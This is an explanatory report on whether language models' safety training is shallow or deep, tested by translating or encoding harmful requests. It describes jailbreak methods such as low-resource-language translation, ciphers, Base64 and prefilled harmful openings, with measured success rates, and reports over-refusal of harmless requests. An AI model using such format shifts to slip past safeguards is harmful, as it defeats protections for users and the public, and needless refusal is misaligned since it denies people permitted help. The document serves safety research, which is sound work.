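# Input-Format Shifts as a Test of Whether a Language Model's Values Are Shallow or Deep

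## How models learn to refuse, and what a format shift changes

A large language model is a program that continues text by producing likely next words. Developers turn it into a chat assistant in two stages. In the first, pretraining, the model gains its languages and most of its knowledge from an enormous body of text. In the second, it learns to behave like an assistant. This stage includes *safety training*, which teaches the model to decline harmful requests and answer harmless ones.

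An *input-format shift* changes how a request is written (its language, encoding, dialect or style) and is meant to leave what it asks for unchanged. Such a shift sometimes gets a model to answer a request it would otherwise refuse. This is a security problem, and it is also evidence about what the model learned from safety training. Safety behaviour is *shallow* if it depends on surface features of the request, such as particular words or the script, and *deep* if it depends on the request's meaning, in any form the model can understand.

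### Pretraining and safety training

In pretraining, the model guesses the next piece of a passage, and an algorithm adjusts the model's internal numbers to make the right guess a little more likely. The text doesn't need labels, so developers can use nearly any text they can collect. Apertus, a family of models from Swiss public institutions, is a convenient example because its makers publish their data and training methods. Xu, Turki and colleagues (2026) report in *Apertus 1.5* that the first version trained on 15 trillion tokens (pieces of words) in over 1,000 languages.

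A model fresh from pretraining does not refuse reliably. It learns to refuse in two ways, usually from imitation first and then from feedback. In imitation, the model trains on pairs of requests and good answers, some of which are refusals. In feedback, the model writes several answers to one request, a person or another model picks out better and worse ones, and training makes answers like the better ones more likely.

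Apertus 1.5 was trained with AI feedback. For the smaller of its two models, a judge model scored twelve candidate answers to each request, and the best and worst formed a training pair. A short further stage used 8,354 safety prompts from an English dataset, along with the Apertus charter, a published statement of principles. The judge read an answer alongside the charter and criticised the answer, and training then pushed the model towards what it would have written if it had seen that criticism.

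The models learned to refuse mostly from feedback. Only about 16,000 of the 3.7 million text examples in the imitation stage, fewer than one in two hundred, were refusal-style safety examples. Xu and colleagues tracked the smaller model on the hard part of OR-Bench, a set of mostly harmless requests that look dangerous. It refused 3.6% of them after imitation and 81.5% after feedback. Most of this large increase came in the best-against-worst stage, which took less than twelve hours. Some of the requests deserve a refusal, so 81.5% is not an exact error rate.

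Other models show a similar imbalance between the stages. Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, collected the published figures for two open models. Olmo 3 7B had 5.93 trillion tokens of pretraining, and its family had 45 billion tokens of later training. SmolLM3 had 8 trillion and 37.5 billion. In both cases, later training used less than 1% of the pretraining total, and only a small part of it concerned safety. In the imitation data that *Olmo 3* (2025) lists for its 7B reasoning model, about 90,000 of 2.27 million examples concern safety. Most of the rest are mathematics and code.

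The safety examples vary in some ways. One of Olmo 3's sources is the dataset behind *WildGuard* (2024), a tool for moderating chatbots. Its training set has 86,759 items, including direct and devious requests, both harmful and harmless, with refusals and compliant answers. The main gap in such collections is variety of language.

Neuwinger, Yukhymenko and Schlag (2026), in *How I Aligned Your Model*, explain why safety training data is scarce in smaller languages. Native speakers willing to write harmful prompts are expensive and slow to recruit, and expert testers rarely cover small languages at scale. Machine translation misses local context. The worst problem is that a well-trained model is likely to refuse to translate a harmful prompt. Their workaround is to remove the harmful words, translate the harmless text that remains, and fill the gaps afterwards. Dan, Beniwal and Hartvigsen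 (2026), in *A Survey of Toxicity Detection and Mitigation Strategies for Multilingual Language Models*, describe feedback data as similarly concentrated in a few well-resourced languages. *Low-resource languages* are those with little text available for training models. A model may be pretrained on a fair amount of Swahili text but trained on hardly any refusals in Swahili.

The second stage of training may have taught refusal well even though it was small. Vergara-Browne and colleagues measured how much information someone must add to a pretrained model to get strong performance on a task, and for some tasks 151 kilobytes was enough, about the size of one photograph. They tested mathematics, translation and instruction following, so the result may not apply to refusal. But it does show that a small addition can redirect abilities the model already has, and such an addition need not depend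 on wording instead of meaning. Still, the imbalance between the two stages gives reason to suspect what researchers call *mismatched generalization*, in which a model's abilities extend to inputs that its safety training does not reach.

### Tokens

Before a model processes text, a program called a tokenizer cuts the text into tokens, which range from whole common words to single bytes. The model receives only the tokens' ID numbers, so the same question written in two ways can produce sequences with almost nothing in common.

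The number of tokens a text takes depends on its script and on the tokenizer. In *Inherited Weights*, Câmara (2026) counted tokens for the same 27 articles of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights in 31 languages. (Câmara's company is developing a tokenizer, but the texts and the seven tokenizers in the count are public.) Under the newest commercial tokenizer, from 2024, Amharic took 6.8 times as many tokens as English, and Hindi took 1.5 times as many. *Defragmenting Language Models* (2026) reports that Hindi takes more than four times as many tokens as English under the tokenizer of Qwen3, a Chinese open model. So a translation into Hindi is a bigger disturbance for some models than for others.

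Across the 111 languages in *Defragmenting Language Models*, a language's script predicted how finely its text was split into tokens better than the amount of available text did. Hindi, which is not a low-resource language, fared worse than many smaller languages written in Latin letters. In *Reducing Tokenization Premiums for Low-Resource Languages* (2026), changing only the script of Tamasheq, a Berber language, from its native Tifinagh to Latin letters steeply reduced the token count. An experimenter who moves a request from English to Amharic therefore changes both how much text in the request's language the model was trained on and how finely the tokenizer splits the request.

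### The kinds of shift

The table shows one harmless question in each of the forms that experimenters use.

| Form | What changes | The question |
|---|---|---|
| Plain English | Nothing | How do I return a library book? |
| Translation | The language | Как вернуть книгу в библиотеку? (Russian) |
| Transliteration | The script, within one language | Kak vernut knigu v biblioteku? (the same Russian in Latin letters) |
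| Code-switching | Two or more languages share one message | ¿Cómo puedo return un library book? |
| Cipher | A rule replaces each letter with another | Krz gr L uhwxuq d oleudub errn? (each letter moves three places along the alphabet) |
| Encoding | A public technical standard rewrites the characters | SG93IGRvIEkgcmV0dXJuIGEgbGlicmFyeSBib29rPw== (Base64, a standard for sending data as plain text) |
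| Dialect | The regional or social variety of a language | Library book how to return ah? (colloquial Singapore English) |
| Register | The level of formality and the style | Kindly advise me of the procedure for returning borrowed materials to the library. |

Ciphers are meant to hide messages and encodings let machines store or send them, but both present a model with English sentences that contain no recognisable English words. Changes in dialect or register are at the other extreme because they keep most of the vocabulary, and any fluent reader can follow them without effort.

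Real prompts often combine several forms. Dan and colleagues sort multilingual attacks along four axes: whether the message uses one language or several, whether the script is standard or mixed, whether there is a translation step, and whether the harm is universal or depends on local norms. The first three fit the definition of an input-format shift, but the fourth doesn't quite. Neuwinger and colleagues test prompts in their original English, in translation, and in a localised version that swaps in a group or event from the target culture. Localising is a sensible way to find failures, but it changes what the request is about, so a failure may come from the model not knowing the local reference.

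Even the purer shifts, which are meant to leave the request unchanged, may not fully succeed. A translator has to choose among near-synonyms, and the stiff wording of the last row makes the writer sound like an office clerk, while the Singapore version sounds like a friend. That difference wouldn't matter in a request about a library book, but a model could reasonably respond to it in a question about medicines, where it might matter who seems to be asking.

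### How researchers score the answers

Researchers usually send a model a fixed list of harmful requests, first in plain form and then in a shifted format, and sort the responses. The *refusal rate* is the share of requests that the model declines. The *harmful compliance rate* is the share of harmful requests that it answers instead of declining; many papers call this the attack success rate or jailbreak success rate. *Over-refusal* means declining a harmless request, and researchers measure it on a separate list of harmless requests.

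A model that refused everything would have a harmful compliance rate of zero, so the refusal rate on harmless prompts has to be reported with the other scores. Neuwinger and colleagues found that two open models, Qwen3.5-27B and GPT-OSS-20B, had the same harmful compliance rate, 0.4%, on translated versions of a standard list of harmful prompts. On the matching harmless prompts, Qwen3.5 refused 3.5% and GPT-OSS refused 31.8%.

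Under a format shift, the refusal rate and the harmful compliance rate often don't add up to 100%, because the model may give replies that are neither refusals nor harmful compliance. *Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety* (2026) includes counts for Llama 3 8B, an older model from 2024, on 315 harmful prompts in each of ten languages. One judge model labelled 307 of the English answers safe, 8 unsafe and none invalid, the usual label for an irrelevant or unintelligible reply. It labelled 111 of the Swahili answers safe, 133 unsafe and 71 invalid. The harmful compliance rate in Swahili is therefore 42% if invalid answers are counted, or 55% if they are excluded.

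Not every study keeps the third category. *When Safety Speaks a Language* (2026) instructs its judges to count incoherent or repetitive answers as safe. This is defensible if the only concern is whether the model produces harmful output, but it is a bad way to find out what a model has learned, because a model that cannot follow the language scores as well as one that understood the request and declined. The remedy is a *comprehension control*, a check that the model understood the shifted request, usually made with harmless requests in the same format.

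Researchers also have to sort the answers. The simplest method searches them for stock phrases of apology or refusal, but it works badly. In *Single Canonical Prompts Underestimate LLM Safety's Surface-Form Sensitivity* (2026), one such detector labelled under 1% of answers unsafe and missed most of the unsafe ones. Human readers do much better, but they are slow, and a study in thirty languages needs readers for each one. Most recent work therefore uses a *model judge*, a second language model that reads the request and the answer, then labels the answer.

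Model judges need checking against people, and the usual measure is Cohen's kappa, which discounts the agreement that two raters would reach by luck:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed share of matching labels and $p_e$ is the share expected by chance. The correction for chance is large when most answers are safe. In *Single Canonical Prompts*, two judges from different companies gave the same verdict on unsafe compliance for 95.2% of 250 answers, but kappa was only 0.67, so chance alone would have matched about 85% of the labels. The main judge agreed more closely with a human reader, with a kappa of 0.86 on unsafe compliance across 185 answers.

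That is good evidence for English, Chinese and mixed-language answers, which the human check covered, but the evidence for low-resource languages is thinner. In *Response-Based Knowledge Distillation*, the human check covered 300 answers in ten languages, including Swahili and Javanese. People marked 136 answers unsafe and the judge marked 150, but they may still have disagreed on many individual answers. *When Safety Speaks a Language* has a better check. Three judges voted, and they agreed with human labels about 94% of the time on average, on 200 answers per language, though this figure isn't corrected for chance. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026), a project of Canada's National Research Council, found that how much judges disagree with one another also varies with the type of harm and the safety criterion.

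Human judgments are an imperfect standard too. Neuwinger and colleagues asked safety experts who spoke the languages to check their prompts. The experts agreed with 91% of the "harmful" labels but only 65% of the "harmless" ones, often because they thought a softened prompt was still harmful. So some of what a study counts as over-refusal is refusal of prompts those experts would also call harmful. The scoring could easily produce a gap of two or three points between formats, but not the gap between 8 unsafe answers in English and 133 in Swahili.

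Suppose a model refuses a request in English but answers the same request in Swahili. If it understood both versions and the judge assessed both answers correctly, then the switch in language changed its behaviour. This raises the question of what the model learned when it learned to refuse.

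## What shallow and deep safety training would each predict

In *Jailbroken*, Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023) proposed two reasons why a model still answers some harmful requests after safety training: competing objectives and mismatched generalization. They worked with models from early 2023, so their measurements are out of date. But both hypotheses depend on the split between pretraining and later training, and developers still train models that way.

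### Two hypotheses

Competing objectives arise because developers train one model to predict text well, follow instructions and decline harmful requests, and a prompt can set these goals against each other. Wei and colleagues studied prompts that dictate how the reply must open. The instruction looks harmless, and training penalises a model for refusing harmless instructions, so the model obeys. In ordinary text, a refusal is very unlikely to follow an agreeable opening, so pretraining makes the model likely to continue with the answer. When the experimenters asked for a neutral greeting instead, most of the effect disappeared.

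More training of the same sort wouldn't remove this conflict, in their view, because it is built into the training objective. The objective used for InstructGPT, a forerunner of GPT-4, rewards answers that people prefer, but it also penalises the model for moving far from its pretrained version and for getting worse at predicting ordinary text.

Wei and colleagues' main example of mismatched generalization, in which a model has abilities that its safety training doesn't cover, is Base64. Large models learn to read Base64 in pretraining, but their safety data probably contained no refusals of Base64 requests, so they treat such a request like any other instruction. The evidence for this was indirect because the models were proprietary.

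Greater ability can make the mismatch worse. GPT-4 could follow instructions written in Base64 and GPT-3.5 Turbo couldn't, so GPT-4 had a weakness that the less capable model lacked. Wei and colleagues concluded that developers need *safety-capability parity*, meaning safety mechanisms as sophisticated as the model's abilities. For example, a filter would have to decode Base64 to flag a harmful request written in it.

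This is convincing for separate filters, but its implications for the model's own refusals are less clear. If the model refuses using the same understanding it uses to answer, then once it learns to read a new format it can also refuse in that format, and parity requires no extra safety training. Deep safety training would work this way, and Wei and colleagues argue only that scale doesn't guarantee it.

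### Four explanations of one failure

Suppose again that a model refuses a request in English and answers it in another format. At least four things could have happened.

The model may have learned to refuse when it meets surface features that went with refusals in training, such as certain English words. If so, translating a harmful request removes those features, and the model gives a competent answer. Harmless requests help to test for this, because in English such a model would also refuse some innocent questions that contain alarming words, such as how to kill a frozen program, and it should stop refusing them in the new format. If the safety data included many disguised requests, a model might instead refuse anything in cipher, harmful or not. It would then have a very low harmful compliance rate even though its safety behaviour was still shallow.

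Alternatively, refusal may depend on meaning, but the model recognises harm less well in the new format. Harm often depends on a small detail. A question about giving someone a medicine becomes alarming with the words "without her noticing", and a model with middling Swahili could understand the mention of medicine but miss that phrase. It would then refuse blatant requests and answer subtle ones. *Discerning What Matters* (Kilov, Hendy and colleagues, 2025) raises a related worry about tests of moral reasoning. Models generally beat non-expert people on standard ethical vignettes, but the vignettes don't test whether they can spot which facts matter morally. An unfamiliar format probably makes those facts harder to spot.

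The model may also recognise the harm but comply because another objective, such as following instructions, outweighs avoiding it. Wei and colleagues call this "competing objectives". It fits ciphers better than plain translations, because a request in cipher often comes with instructions for decoding it and replying in the same cipher. If this explanation is right, attaching similar instructions to a plain English request should also raise harmful compliance.

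Finally, the model may not have understood the request. Its reply is then irrelevant or garbled, and it should do equally badly on harmless requests in the same format. Such replies, which Wei and colleagues labelled "unclear", are not evidence of either shallow or deep training.

| Explanation | Harmful, old format | Harmless, old format | Harmful, new format | Harmless, new format |
|---|---|---|---|---|
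| None needed: refusal is deep and the model understands | Refuses | Answers | Refuses | Answers |
| Surface features trigger refusal | Refuses | Answers, but refuses some requests with alarming words | Answers competently | Answers competently, alarming words included |
| The model recognises harm less well | Refuses | Answers | Refuses blatant requests, answers many subtle ones | Answers most, may refuse a few more by mistake |
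| Another objective wins | Refuses | Answers | Answers, though it can label the request harmful | Answers |
| The model did not understand | Refuses | Answers | Gives an irrelevant or garbled reply | Gives an irrelevant or garbled reply |

The harmless requests in the new format are much more useful here than the old format, where the rows barely differ. Suppose a model gives every request a harm score and refuses when the score exceeds a threshold. In this invented example, it refuses 95 of 100 harmful requests in English and 30 of 100 harmless ones that look dangerous. If the new format strips out trigger words, all the scores drop, and the model might refuse only 40 of the harmful requests and 5 of the harmless ones. If the new format makes recognition noisier, the scores spread out and the two groups overlap more, so the model might refuse 60 of the harmful requests and 40 of the harmless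 ones. Harmful compliance rises in both cases, but over-refusal falls in the first and rises in the second.

Real results may be ambiguous, because a model that fails to notice harm in Swahili would also score lower on every measure, and its refusal rates would look like those of a model whose trigger words were missing from the input. To help tell the two apart, researchers can ask the model, in Swahili, whether the request is harmful. A wrong answer suggests weak recognition, but a right answer is harder to interpret because the question itself may prompt a check that the model doesn't make when it only receives the request.

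Mismatched generalization includes both reliance on surface triggers and weak recognition of harm, because in each case safety training has failed to cover something the model can do. So evidence for mismatched generalization doesn't by itself show that safety training is shallow. The two problems may also need different fixes. Learning more Swahili might be enough to improve a model that recognises harm poorly in Swahili, but it wouldn't help one that relies on English trigger words.

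### Competence and performance

Psychologists have long interpreted failed tests mainly by distinguishing competence, which is what a system knows, from performance, which is what it does when someone calls on that knowledge. The distinction comes from the linguist Noam Chomsky. For example, a native English speaker who says "I swimmed yesterday" still knows the past tense of "swim". *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons* (Firestone, 2020) applies this distinction to machines.

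Firestone describes two failures, only one of which was misleading. Babies drop their toys as if they knew nothing about gravity, but they stare longer at an object that floats without support than at one that rests on a surface, so they may drop things only because of poor motor control. Chimpanzees raised among English speakers don't learn to speak, but their vocal tracts might be what prevents them. Researchers therefore taught sign language to a chimpanzee called Nim Chimpsky. Nim learned some words and short phrases but never the grammar, so it is safer to conclude that chimpanzees lack the competence. In both cases, researchers removed an obstacle and tested again. A comprehension control serves a similar purpose when testing a format shift.

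Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, describe three kinds of obstacle that can make a language model fail despite competence, and all three could affect refusal. First, a test may demand an extra skill, such as decoding a cipher before judging a request. Second, a model may lack room to compute, for example when it has to answer immediately without first writing out the decoded text. Third, one mechanism may interfere with another. In small networks trained on modular arithmetic, memorised answers kept degrading the results after the network had formed a general method. By analogy, a model might have both a general grasp of harm and a cruder rule triggered by English phrases, and the cruder rule might sometimes prevail. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) lists prompt format and tokenization among the factors that affect performance, and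 an input-format shift changes both.

A model that fails to refuse may still have come close to refusing. *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models* (2023) suggests assessing a model's competence by the probabilities it assigns to strings of text, and its performance by how it behaves when prompted. Applied to refusal, this would mean comparing how probable a refusal was in each format. A model that answers in Swahili after giving refusal a 45% chance was closer to refusing than one that gave it almost none.

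The analogy with knowledge is limited, though. Recognising harm is a competence, but refusing is closer to a habit or a preference, and a model can have the first without the second. People answer some moral dilemmas differently in a foreign language, and few would conclude that they have no values. But someone who kept promises only in English would have a strange commitment to them. If the concern is misuse, an answer that helps someone do harm is just as bad when the model could have refused. The distinction between competence and habit mainly helps in finding the cause of a failure and choosing a fix.

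A model can also pass a test without having deep values. It may refuse in French because its safety data contained French refusals, and a cipher that circulated widely last year may be in this year's training set. *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (2026) describes a more general problem, which Haas and colleagues call the facsimile problem, that a model may imitate moral reasoning without having stable commitments. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) describes it as the difficulty of distinguishing reasoning from reproducing patterns in training data.

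Bayes' rule shows how much a pass should count:

$$\frac{P(\text{deep}\mid\text{pass})}{P(\text{shallow}\mid\text{pass})}=\frac{P(\text{pass}\mid\text{deep})}{P(\text{pass}\mid\text{shallow})}\times\frac{P(\text{deep})}{P(\text{shallow})}$$

Suppose, again with made-up percentages, that a deep model passes 95% of the time. If the format was in the safety data, a shallow model might pass 90% of the time, so a pass multiplies the odds that the model is deep by only about 1.06. If the format was absent, a shallow model might pass only 10% of the time, and a pass multiplies those odds by 9.5. With the deep model failing 5% of the time and the shallow one 90%, a failure multiplies the odds that the model is shallow by 18. But a deep model that only half understands the format might fail half the time, which would lower that multiplier to 1.8. A good test therefore needs both a comprehension control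 and some knowledge of the training data. For most commercial models, outsiders can get only the comprehension control.

### Millière's case that current alignment is shallow

Millière (2025), in *Normative Conflicts and Shallow AI Alignment*, argues that the usual training methods can produce only shallow safety. Training on preferences rewards particular responses to particular inputs, so it generalises to similar prompts but not to unfamiliar ones. Developers patch each newly discovered attack, and attackers find another. When a prompt sets helpfulness against harmlessness, the model follows whichever disposition the wording activates more strongly. People can be manipulated this way too, but they can stop and weigh the competing duties, as a careful employee does when someone claiming to be a colleague urgently asks for access to a system. Millière thinks ordinary language models have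 no comparable process.

Reasoning models write out intermediate steps before they answer, but this doesn't always prevent harmful answers. Millière tested DeepSeek's R1, from early 2025, and found cases where its written reasoning included a safety concern but its final answer was still harmful. He is more hopeful about deliberative alignment, an OpenAI method that trains a model to reason about written safety policies. It made OpenAI's o1 less likely both to comply with harmful requests and to refuse harmless ones. On one benchmark, o1 still failed against 28% of attacks when testers used the most effective techniques. Both models are now old, so these results can't settle how current reasoning models behave.

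Millière considers the objection that people are vulnerable even though they can deliberate. He answers that they mostly fail when they don't deliberate, because they are under time pressure or miss the conflict, and that training makes them harder to fool. Another objection is that developers could skip deliberation by intervening on a model's internal workings. He replies that such defences can still be beaten and that they greatly increase refusals of harmless prompts.

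Millière's paper with Rathkopf suggests a harder objection. If failures can hide competence, a list of successful attacks cannot show that a model lacks the capacity to weigh norms. The R1 cases look more like another objective overriding this capacity than like its absence. *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?* (2026) also argues that recent papers have overstated the empirical evidence against models' moral reasoning, though reasoning well about a dilemma doesn't ensure good behaviour when a user is pushing for a harmful answer. Millière can accept much of this, since he also requires that a model's behaviour match the outcome of its reasoning.

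Format shifts test only part of his argument. His main evidence comes from conflicts between norms, and he classes ciphers and low-resource languages as obfuscation, which works when a model can carry out a disguised instruction but cannot identify it as a violation. Format shifts can, however, test his claim that safety training generalises only to similar prompts. If that is right, models should often fail in formats that they understand well but that their safety data left out.

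A model could pass every format-shift test and still be shallow by Millière's standard. For example, it might refuse a whole category of requests out of fixed habit, in every language it can read. Its refusals would depend on meaning, so they would qualify as deep on these tests, but the model would never weigh one consideration against another.

### Shallow in the answer

Safety researchers also use "shallow" for something else. Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, found that safety training mostly changes the first few tokens of a model's answer. They compared chat models with their pretrained versions, token by token, along a set of harmful answers. At each position $k$ they computed the KL divergence, a measure of how far apart two sets of probabilities are:

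$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_{\text{aligned}}(\cdot\mid x,y_{<k})\,\|\,\pi_{\text{base}}(\cdot\mid x,y_{<k})\big)$$

Here $x$ is the request, $y_{<k}$ is the part of the answer before position $k$, and each $\pi$ gives one model's probabilities for the next token. The divergence was much larger over the first few tokens than later.

The first few tokens of an answer had a large effect on whether it was harmful. On 330 harmful instructions, the pretrained version of Llama 2 7B gave harmful answers 68.6% of the time. When the experimenters started its answers with a short apology and refusal, the rate fell to 2.1% without any safety training. When they gave the chat version the first five tokens of a harmful answer, it went on to produce harmful content 42.1% of the time. Further training on 256 examples of answers that start harmfully and then turn into refusals cut this to 2.8%.

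Llama 2 is an old model, but newer work pursues the same idea. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) reports that training in stages suppressed unsafe tokens about three times as strongly in total as standard preference training, and that much of the gain came well past the opening of the answer. In *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025), the experimenters inserted the marker that normally opens the assistant's turn partway through an answer. The model's internal activity at that marker distinguished harmful answers from harmless ones better the further the answer had run. So a model can contain information about harm that it doesn't use in its ordinary output.

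Depth in this sense is how far into an answer safety training has an effect, while a format shift tests how refusal depends on the request. A model could recognise harmful requests in forty languages even if its training affects only the first few words of its answers. Training could also suppress harmful content throughout an answer, but only when the request is in English. Qi and colleagues note that safety depth "may be multi-dimensional". The two kinds of shallowness are harder to tell apart when an experiment also changes the form of the reply. For example, a demand to answer in cipher removes the familiar English opening that a refusal may rely on, so either kind could cause a failure. Changing only the request and letting the model reply in plain English makes it easier to identify the cause.

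## Experiments with translated requests

Translation is an easy format shift to test because experimenters can translate an existing list of harmful requests. In 2023, translation alone was enough to make GPT-4 answer about half the requests on one such list. In newer results, some models behave almost identically across languages, others still have large gaps, and a few are least safe in English.

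### GPT-4 and MultiJail in 2023

Yong, Menghini and Bach (2023), in *Low-Resource Languages Jailbreak GPT-4*, translated 520 harmful instructions into twelve languages with Google Translate. They sent the translations to the June 2023 version of GPT-4, translated its replies back into English and sorted them by hand. The table gives the results for English and seven of the twelve languages.

| Language | Answered | Refused | Unclear |
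|---|---|---|---|
| English | 1.0% | 99.0% | 0.0% |
| Italian | 0.6% | 99.2% | 0.2% |
| Hindi | 6.5% | 91.9% | 1.5% |
| Bengali | 13.3% | 80.8% | 6.0% |
| Scots Gaelic | 43.1% | 45.2% | 11.7% |
| Zulu | 53.1% | 17.1% | 29.8% |
| Hmong | 28.9% | 4.6% | 66.5% |
| Guarani | 16.0% | 18.3% | 65.8% |

The paper's best-known figure, 79%, is the share of requests that GPT-4 answered in at least one of the four low-resource languages (the last four rows), which is why it is higher than any of these. By the same measure, the figure was 22% for four mid-resource languages and 11% for four high-resource languages.

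Hmong looks safer than Zulu in the first column only because most of GPT-4's Hmong replies were nonsense, or identified the language or translated the request instead of answering it. Among its clear replies, GPT-4 answered the request 86% of the time in Hmong and 76% in Zulu. So it could do things in these languages that its safety training didn't cover, which Yong and colleagues call mismatched generalization. They sent no harmless requests for comparison, so they couldn't tell whether GPT-4 answered because the English trigger words were absent or because it was bad at recognising harm in Zulu.

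Deng and colleagues published a second test, MultiJail, in the same year. It has 315 prompts in each of ten languages, including English, Chinese, Swahili and Javanese. According to *PowerBench* (2026), their study covered users who simply ask in a less-resourced language and users who also add an instruction meant to defeat the model's safeguards. In *Multilingual Jailbreaking of LLMs Using Low-Resource Languages*, Marx and Dunaiski (2026) cite a harmful compliance rate of 83.49% from that study, for a 2023 version of GPT-3.5 Turbo in Swahili. They don't say which situation the figure came from, which makes it hard to interpret, because an added instruction can raise harmful compliance in English too.

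These models are now history, but researchers still use the MultiJail prompts.

### A larger test with MultiJail

In *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?*, Zhang, Patel and colleagues (2026) ran MultiJail on 16 models from five companies. They tested most of the models at four settings for how randomly the model picks its words, which made 61 configurations in total. Each configuration answered every prompt ten times, for about 1.9 million answers. GPT-5.2 judged the answers, and two people who checked 300 of its verdicts agreed with 93% and 97% of them. Most of the models were small or fast versions, such as GPT-4.1 mini, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash.

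A harmful compliance rate lumps together several reasons for failing. To separate them, Zhang and colleagues borrowed item response theory, which psychologists use to estimate the ability of test-takers and the difficulty of questions at the same time. Here the test-takers are models, the questions are harmful prompts, and a safe answer counts as correct:

$$P(\text{safe}_{ijL}) = \sigma\big(\alpha_i\,[(\theta_j + \delta_{jL}) - (\beta_i + \gamma_L + \tau_{iL})]\big)$$

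The function $\sigma$ turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1, with zero becoming 50%. The other terms are:

- $\theta_j$, the general robustness of model $j$.
- $\delta_{jL}$, an adjustment to that model's robustness in language $L$. If it is negative, the model is less safe in that language than in English.
- $\beta_i$, the hardness of prompt $i$, estimated from the English answers.
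- $\gamma_L$, the extra difficulty that language $L$ adds to every prompt, for every model.
- $\tau_{iL}$, the extra difficulty of one particular prompt in one particular language.
- $\alpha_i$, how sharply the prompt separates safer models from less safe ones.

In English, $\delta$, $\gamma$ and $\tau$ are all zero. If a hypothetical model has a robustness of 2, a prompt has a hardness of 0, and $\alpha$ is 1, the chance of a safe answer in English is 88%. If Swahili adds 0.5 to the difficulty of every prompt and another 1.5 to this one, the total drops to zero and the chance of a safe answer to 50%. A raw rate would show only that drop, while the formula shows that three quarters of the added difficulty is specific to this prompt and one quarter comes from Swahili in general.

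The data alone can't determine that division, because raising $\gamma$ by one and lowering every $\tau$ by one gives the same predictions. Zhang and colleagues therefore chose the 40 prompts that behaved most alike across languages, held their gaps close to zero, and also pushed most of the other gaps towards zero. In simulations, this way of choosing prompts worked well when translation made some prompts harder and others easier, but it failed when translation made half of them harder and none easier. The raw rates for each language are therefore more reliable than the exact split between $\gamma$ and $\tau$.

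#### Models that were least safe in English

English was the least safe language for 22 of the 61 configurations, and these were concentrated in a few families.

| Family | Configurations | Harmful compliance across all ten languages | Configurations least safe in English |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT | 12 | 4.2–6.6% | 0 |
| Claude | 5 | 2.3–4.4% | 2 |
| Gemini | 24 | 3.5–11.8% | 0 |
| Grok | 16 | 5.3–28.1% | 16 |
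| DeepSeek | 4 | 2.9–3.0% | 4 |

GPT models often did worst in Swahili or Javanese, as the 2023 results would suggest. The Grok models, however, gave harmful answers to 22.0% of English prompts and 12.3% of Bengali ones. Most of that difference came from the versions that answer without reasoning first, which gave harmful answers to 35.4% of English prompts and 18.8% of Bengali ones. For the reasoning versions, the rates were 10.0% and 6.8%.

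The count of 22 overstates how many separate models behave this way, because different settings of the same model tend to agree. All four DeepSeek configurations are the same model, which complied with only about 3% of harmful requests overall, leaving little room for a large gap between languages. If each model is counted once, English was the least safe language for 6 of 16.

Zhang and colleagues repeated the test on XSafety, another multilingual set of harmful prompts, and again found 22 configurations that were least safe in English, this time out of 53. The reversal therefore probably isn't a quirk of MultiJail. But the 22 were not the same ones, with eight more GPT configurations and eight fewer Grok ones. Which companies' models show the reversal thus depends partly on the requests in the test, and shouldn't be treated as a fixed trait of those models.

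#### Was it incomprehension?

Grok might have looked safer in Bengali because it couldn't follow the prompts. To test this, Zhang and colleagues had GPT-4.1 mini search Grok's answers in English and three low-resource languages for signs that it hadn't understood, such as asking for a translation or replying off topic. It found such signs in about 4% of the Javanese answers, 2% of the Swahili ones and under 1% of the Bengali ones. With those answers removed, the harmful compliance rate was 22.3% in English, 16.1% in Javanese, 15.0% in Swahili and 12.5% in Bengali.

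This rules out only the crudest kind of incomprehension, because the check counted any refusal as a genuine response. A model that half understood a Javanese prompt and refused because of one alarming word would pass.

Across ten answers to the same question, a model also switched between safe and unsafe answers more often in low-resource languages. A study that asks each question only once will therefore be least reliable in these languages, where researchers most expect to find problems.

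#### Bad translations

Translation quality explained only about 1% of the variation in the prompt-specific gaps. Native speakers rated 945 translated prompts in Chinese, Thai and Bengali, and their ratings barely correlated with $\tau$ (−0.01). Automatic measures of quality correlated only slightly more strongly, at about −0.10.

A few bad translations still had a large effect on the results. The native speakers rated 40 of the 945 translations as poor or unintelligible and found noticeable problems in another 66. The Bengali translation turned a request about hot-wiring a car into one about warming it up, which a model has little reason to refuse. The hot-wiring prompt accounts for seven of the fifteen largest gaps in the study, each in a different language. Zhang and colleagues report that the largest gaps cluster in physical harms, especially theft, but this one prompt may account for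 some of that cluster.

Even an accurate translation can change how a request comes across. Among 30 well-translated prompts with very large gaps, native speakers found 12 that relied on something foreign to the target culture, such as an American identity number, or that sounded less threatening in the new language. GPT-5.2 classified 45 of MultiJail's 315 English prompts as harmless or mostly harmless, so some of the "harmful compliance" in any MultiJail study is probably a reasonable response to a harmless request.

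Zhang and colleagues also measured how well different kinds of information predict whether an answer will be safe. Their measure is the chance that a method ranks a random safe case above a random unsafe one, so guessing scores 0.5. Language alone scored 0.531, while the full formula scored 0.940. Language predicted safety poorly partly because differences between model families offset each other, with GPT weaker in Swahili and Grok weaker in English. When the researchers left one language out of the data, the formula still scored 0.875 on it, so much of what makes a prompt likely to succeed evidently carries over from one language to another.

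### Translation alone and translation with an attack

Marx and Dunaiski tested seven commercial models on MultiJail requests in English and in machine translations into Afrikaans, Swahili, Xhosa and Zulu. Translation alone mostly failed to elicit harmful replies. Only DeepSeek-V3 had a harmful compliance rate above 10% in any language, with 17.4% in Zulu and 13.0% in Swahili. Language clearly affected how often a model gave an irrelevant reply, but its effect on how often the reply was harmful was not statistically significant (p = 0.089).

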